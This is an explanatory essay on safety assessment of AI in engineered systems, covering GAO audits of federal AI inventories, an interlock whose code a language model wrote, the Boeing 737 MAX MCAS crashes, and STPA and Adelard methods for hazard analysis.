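Organisations that try to list all their AI make mistakes. The best-known audit of such lists is *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes. Twenty civilian agencies had reported 1,241 current or planned uses of AI. The GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories, though that figure does not show how many uses the agencies missed. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports* adds that earlier Stanford research had similar findings.

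That result is easy to misread as evidence of undercounting. Most of the errors were missing details, such as whether a system was already in use. Many of the others made the lists too long:

| Problem | Agencies affected |
|---|---|
| Required details missing | 13 |
| Research projects that the rules excluded | 9 (277 entries) |
| Duplicate entries | 4 |
| Entries that were not AI | 2 |

The US State Department alone removed 15 entries after deciding that they weren't AI. The GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in, which can reveal bad entries but not systems that agencies left out. The audit therefore shows that agencies struggled to apply a definition of AI consistently, but not how many systems they missed.

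An earlier GAO audit, from June 2021, comes closer. It covered 20 agencies with law enforcement officers that owned or used facial recognition. Most did not track the systems their staff used that belonged to others, such as state governments or private companies. The GAO advised 13 agencies to start tracking them, and by November 2023 ten had done so. Like the plant with its motor controllers, the agencies had lost track of AI that came from outside, though the audit didn't count the systems they had overlooked.

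The NRC was exempt from the inventory requirement and told the GAO that it had no uses of AI. There was no inventory to check that answer against. A better audit would take a random sample of products that an inventory omits and examine them with their suppliers.

### An interlock that a language model wrote

AI can also help make a component that contains no AI. Suppose a language model wrote the 40 lines of code in an interlock, a device that blocks an unsafe action. This one keeps the door of a shielded room locked while a radioactive source is exposed. The finished code compares a few signals and runs no AI. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more AI-generated code, so a plant may own such an interlock without knowing that a language model wrote its code.

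The interlock has no AI function, and it would be correct to record that finding. There is no need to consider gaps in training data, because nothing in the interlock was trained. But the language model could have introduced a mistake into the code, so the safety file should still record how the code was written.

Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, this use of AI is at usage level B1, because the model helped only during development and the resulting interlock acts automatically. A model that wrote only the tests is harder to place. It makes no decisions at the door, which might suggest level B2, but a test it omits could let an error through to the lock that makes those decisions.

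The technology class is a bigger problem. Nobody can show that a language model will always write correct code, so the model might well be class III, for which the technical report has no suitable methods at either B1 or B2. A strict reading would rule out using the model for the interlock at all. Engineers can avoid this problem by relying on the code instead of the model, because they can review and test 40 lines of ordinary logic with existing methods, regardless of who or what wrote them.

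Standards for conventional tools already allow for this. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that goes into the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can fail to reveal an error but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put an error into the running program. A language model that writes the interlock's code is most naturally T3, and one that writes its tests is T2. For a T3 tool, the team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, failing that, effective measures against the errors it might introduce. A language model has no specification precise enough to test conformance against, so the team has to rely on those measures. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, similarly requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces or reduces a required activity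 and nobody verifies its output.

This may treat a language model too harshly. Companies don't qualify their programmers as T3 tools, and a reviewer can read a model's code just as she reads a colleague's. The comparison is fair if she actually reads it. Compilers get special treatment largely because people rarely check the machine code they produce.

### When checking the finished code is enough

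Suppose the door may unlock only if the source is in its store and the radiation reading is below 10 units. These two yes-or-no conditions have four combinations, and only one should unlock the door. An engineer can test all four in a minute, plus readings just below, at and just above the limit. The model's reliability then hardly matters, because a wrong draft fails the tests and the team asks for another. Adelard likewise says that when AI generates designs, even a high failure rate can be acceptable if a conventional check can reliably pick out a good result.

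The check has to be independent of the model. Suppose the model implements "below 10" as "10 or below" and repeats the error in the tests it writes. The code will unlock the door at exactly 10, and the test will still pass. A test that an engineer writes from the requirement will catch the error. Adelard warns that language models produce plausible but wrong answers, and that fluent text leads people to credit them with an understanding they don't have. Tidy code with sensible comments can mislead a tired reviewer in the same way.

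Independent tests won't catch a mistake in the requirement. If the detector's cable breaks, the reading may drop to zero, which is below 10. If the switch that shows the source's position is also stuck at "stored", the door will unlock with the source exposed, even though the code meets its requirement and passes all four tests. An ordinary HAZOP would find this by combining "reading" with "no", and the team would add a condition that the detector must be working. A human programmer could have made the same omission, so this is a reason to do the hazard analysis properly, not to treat the interlock as AI.

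With the extra condition, there are eight combinations, which are still easy to test. Testing gets harder if the code also stores earlier signals, for example to keep the door unlocked for 30 seconds, because the order of events then matters. Ten successive steps with eight possibilities each give about a billion sequences. Engineers can still cover a small design like this with a model checker, a conventional program that explores every state the logic can reach. The "model" here is a description of the interlock, not a trained model.

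The approach becomes impractical for large programs. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the interlock takes 12 minutes, but a plant-wide control program of 40,000 lines takes 200 hours. A team that adopted a language model to save time will be tempted to have another model read the program. Nobody would then be checking the second model's mistakes, so the team would again have to ask whether its tool needs to be qualified.

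A language model asked to shorten the delay from 30 seconds to 20 may also rewrite an unrelated line. After any later change, the team should compare the old and new versions line by line and repeat all the tests, which takes very little effort for 40 lines.

Checking each interlock thoroughly can still miss a cause of failure that two of them share. Following the NRC's advice on diversity, a plant might buy interlocks from two suppliers and assume that their programmers won't make the same mistake. If both suppliers gave the same ambiguous requirement to the same language model, they could get the same error in two different programming languages. Neither bill of materials would list the model, because neither product contains it, so the plant would have to ask both suppliers what tools they used to write their code.

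## The Boeing 737 MAX: a dangerous automated function with no AI

As with the radiation interlock, a system correctly found to contain no AI can still be very dangerous. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed fixed rules and had no learned component. It repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

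### One sensor and a moving tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during design that the new engines and their housings tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). A wing stalls when this angle is too large. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter the nose-up tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

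MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack then exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that each of the two flight control computers received the reading from its own side, and MCAS was active in only one computer at a time. On flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. That sensor was a badly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

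Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on planes with an optional display, which only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not chosen the display, so its pilots did not get the warning.

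### How small movements added up

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees per command, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about 15% of the stabiliser's 17.1-degree range. Indonesian investigators found that this allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). An international review of the certification, JATR (2019), described MCAS as evolving from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

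The limit also applied to each command separately. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. KNKT traces this to an assumption that pilots would always use the switches to undo the movement completely. A faulty sensor can show a high angle for the rest of the flight, so MCAS could keep acting until the flight ended.

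On Flight 610, one MCAS activation lasted 8 seconds and moved the stabiliser trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, where 0 is fully nose-down. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Three such cycles, each with a net loss of 1.8 units, would use up all 5.4 units of nose-down travel.

Pulling back on the control column didn't stop the stabiliser either. On other 737s, pulling back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active.

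### Three crews with the same problem

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain's entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the stabiliser.

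The crew of flight 610 never identified the problem. In about the last six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, but after he handed over control, the first officer didn't correct the trim enough. The force on the control column reached 46 kilograms, and the aircraft still descended. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that investigators listed nine contributing factors, so MCAS was not the only cause.

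The Ethiopian crew did recognise that they needed the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when they used them, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief corrections, and 5 seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again.

### Why Boeing rated the hazard as "major"

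Boeing's functional hazard assessment included MCAS acting when it shouldn't. Boeing rated this hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

The rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, correct it at once without exceptional skill, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. It assumed they would respond within 3 seconds, but both Lion Air crews took about 8, according to Malaysiakini's report on the Indonesian findings.

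Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which of several emergencies they were in. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses.

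The Indonesian investigators also found that the tests had never covered repeated activation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included moving the simulated stabiliser to MCAS's maximum authority, but AirlineRatings reports that the Indonesian investigators found the tests never included the full 2.5 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, it had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the rating.

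### The case for ignoring the technology

One response to MCAS is to base the depth of an analysis on what a function can do and what it interacts with, whatever technology it uses. For MCAS, a team would ask how far it can move the stabiliser in total, what happens if its only sensor gives a wrong reading, what other effects that fault has in the cockpit, and whether the crew can still take over. The answers would matter just as much if a neural network had issued the commands. The Navy team held that AI changes neither a function's severity nor its control category.

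This approach also avoids some of the mistakes a team can make when deciding whether something is AI. A supplier who calls a neural network "adaptive thermal protection" can't hide that it can stop a pump. The approach would also cover ordinary design decisions, like the braking delay in the Tempe crash.

### STPA step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits this view. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every part works as its makers intended. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps in STPA, and MCAS can illustrate each of them.

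The first step in STPA is to identify the losses the team wants to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Here the loss is the death of people on board, and one hazard is that the stabiliser is so far nose-down that the pilots can't hold the aircraft level. The corresponding safety constraint is that the stabiliser must never move that far. The team also draws a boundary around what it can control. For an aircraft maker, this includes the software and the pilots' procedures but not the weather.

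In the second step, the team draws the control structure. A controller is anything that makes decisions and issues commands, including a person. The pilots and MCAS are both controllers of the stabiliser, and the diagram shows their commands going down and feedback coming up. Each controller has a "process model", its internal picture of what it controls. For MCAS, this includes the angle of attack from one sensor. The pilots' model comes from their instruments, the feel of the column and their training. AirlineRatings notes that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, so their process model left it out.

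In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. The checklist that Hong and colleagues use covers whether each command could cause a hazard if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, too long or stopped too early. A full entry lists the controller, the command, the way it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. An entry could read, "MCAS commands nose-down movement when the true angle of attack is normal, which can leave the stabiliser too far nose-down for the pilots to hold the aircraft level."

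The fourth step asks why each unsafe action might happen. The team looks for missing feedback, wrong process models and unsuitable rules, then writes requirements to prevent them. Three entries for the 737 MAX might look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Problem | Why it might happen | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS lowers the nose when the true angle of attack is normal | Incorrect | Its only sensor reads too high | Compare both sensors, and disable MCAS if they disagree |
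| MCAS lowers the nose again before the pilots have undone its last movement | Mistimed | Its rule assumes that pilots always correct the trim completely | Limit the total movement, however many commands MCAS issues |
| The pilots disconnect the motor while the aircraft is still badly out of trim | Wrong sequence | The runaway procedure has them disconnect the motor before trimming by hand | Have pilots correct the trim electrically before they disconnect the motor |

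A team listing broken parts could easily miss the second entry, because the repeat command followed Boeing's rule exactly. The third concerns people, whom STPA treats as part of the system. The team then repeats the analysis with the new requirements in place. For instance, if a sensor disagreement disables MCAS, the word "absent" prompts the team to check that pilots can fly safely without it.

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The first two rows of the table cover all three. But anyone filling in the table now knows what caused the crashes, so the match doesn't prove that STPA would have prevented them. Boeing had already identified unintended MCAS activation as a hazard. A team using STPA could have made Boeing's assumption about a 3-second response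 and reached the same reassuring conclusion.

### What a general method may not ask

The opposing view is that a general method will cover an AI function, but analysts using it may not ask the right questions about the function's data or limits. Suppose engineers replace the faulty sensor with a neural network that estimates the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, weight and engine power. They train it on 50,000 flights, nearly all from airports near sea level.

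STPA would still identify "MCAS lowers the nose when the true angle of attack is normal" as an unsafe action, and its fourth step would trace the action to an overestimate of that angle. An analyst who knows sensors would then look for a wiring fault, a bad calibration or a late signal. None of these checks would reveal that the network was trained on few take-offs in thin mountain air. Somebody has to ask which flights are missing from the training data to find that gap.

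Defenders of STPA can correctly reply that this is a wrong process model, which analysts using the method are supposed to look for. But an inexperienced analyst wouldn't know from "the estimate might be wrong" to check the altitude of the airports.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap by adding AI-related prompts to STPA. The prompts cover each part of the control loop: the controller's rules, its process model, the process it controls, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. The team considers STPA better suited to AI than many traditional methods but still saw a need for prompts, which gives some support to the opposing view. So far, the prompts cover only a simple control system in operation and don't fully address systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own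 training.

### What studies of STPA on AI systems have found

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested whether the opacity, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs of AI would require major changes to STPA. They applied it themselves to three very different systems: a linear regression that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system, and a text-to-image generator. They found that the main concepts and steps carried over readily with a few adaptations. They also wrote a guide for people without training in system safety and revised it after four people tried an early draft.

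This is good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI, including on a model as simple as a regression, but weaker evidence about what they would miss. The researchers chose the systems, did the analyses and reflected on their own experience, so if they missed a gap in the training data, they might never have noticed.

Hong and colleagues used a language model to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of people the app might affect, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. One unsafe control action was upgrading the app's language model without properly checking the new version, so a general method like STPA can lead to a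 question about AI.

But the team assumed from the start that the language model was unreliable and might invent facts or ignore instructions. That assumption came from existing knowledge about AI, not from STPA. A team that thought the app was an ordinary database search would have drawn a different diagram. The list of 1,159 hazards is also weak evidence that the analysis was complete, since most of them overlapped.

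None of these three studies is a controlled comparison of general and AI-specific methods, so they can't show how many more problems a team finds with AI-specific prompts, or whether the prompts distract it from ordinary design flaws such as reliance on a single sensor. A fair trial would give similar teams the same system, with known problems in both its data and its ordinary design. Half the teams would use plain STPA and half would use STPA with AI prompts. All would work for the same number of hours, because teams with more questions might otherwise find more problems just by working longer.

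### Adelard's middle course

Adelard's advice to analyse the whole system before the AI component draws on both views. The consultancy uses "AI-modulated system" to mean everything that shapes how the technology behaves in use, including operators, data suppliers and the people who train the model. It avoids the more common "AI-enabled" because that implies a benefit nobody has yet demonstrated.

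Adelard's example process has four phases, which could apply to the aircraft with the neural network:

1. Scoping sets the boundary. A narrow one would include only the flight computers, while a wider one would take in the crews and the training data.
2. Modelling describes the system from several viewpoints. An STPA-style diagram would show two controllers moving one stabiliser, a task analysis would show what the crew does when the stick shaker starts, and a supply-chain analysis would include the workshop that calibrates the sensors.
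3. Hazard identification applies guidewords to these models, some of them the familiar "more" and "less" of HAZOP. Others would prompt for AI "pathologies", which are unwanted behaviours such as data drift.
4. Risk acceptance and monitoring decides what the team will tolerate and when it must repeat the analysis. Raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would be an obvious occasion.

Analysing the whole system first can greatly reduce the work on the AI component. Adelard points out that some systems are safe whatever the AI component does, provided something other than the AI limits its outputs. Suppose conventional software prevents MCAS from moving the stabiliser more than 0.6 degrees in total, and flight tests show that any pilot can easily hold the aircraft level at that setting. The network's mistakes then can't cause this hazard, even if nobody can explain them. A limit of 0.6 degrees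 per command wouldn't ensure this, because ten commands could add up to 6 degrees. Adelard adds that being safe under such a limit doesn't justify using AI, since a random number generator would be just as safe.

The whole-system analysis must also examine anyone the design relies on to correct the AI. Adelard considers supervision effective only if the operator can tell when to intervene and can then bring the system to a safe state. It warns that designers sometimes include a person mainly as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond while the stick shaker was active and the speed readings disagreed would have needed the same scrutiny.

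If neither a limit nor a person can contain the AI's mistakes, the team has to examine the component closely. Adelard wants the training data to cover accidents and failures elsewhere in the system, which ordinary operating records rarely include. For example, data from 50,000 normal flights might not include a speed sensor failure during the climb, so nobody would know what angle the network would estimate if one occurred. A team would probably think of that case only if it had studied how the sensors, the network and MCAS affect one another.

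The last part of Adelard's process is unfinished. Adelard calls for research to compile a broad set of AI pathologies and matching guidewords, and to establish how far methods such as HAZOP apply to systems with AI. For now, a team following the process has to write its own questions about the AI component or borrow them, perhaps from Barrett's prompts or Chambers's extra guidewords.
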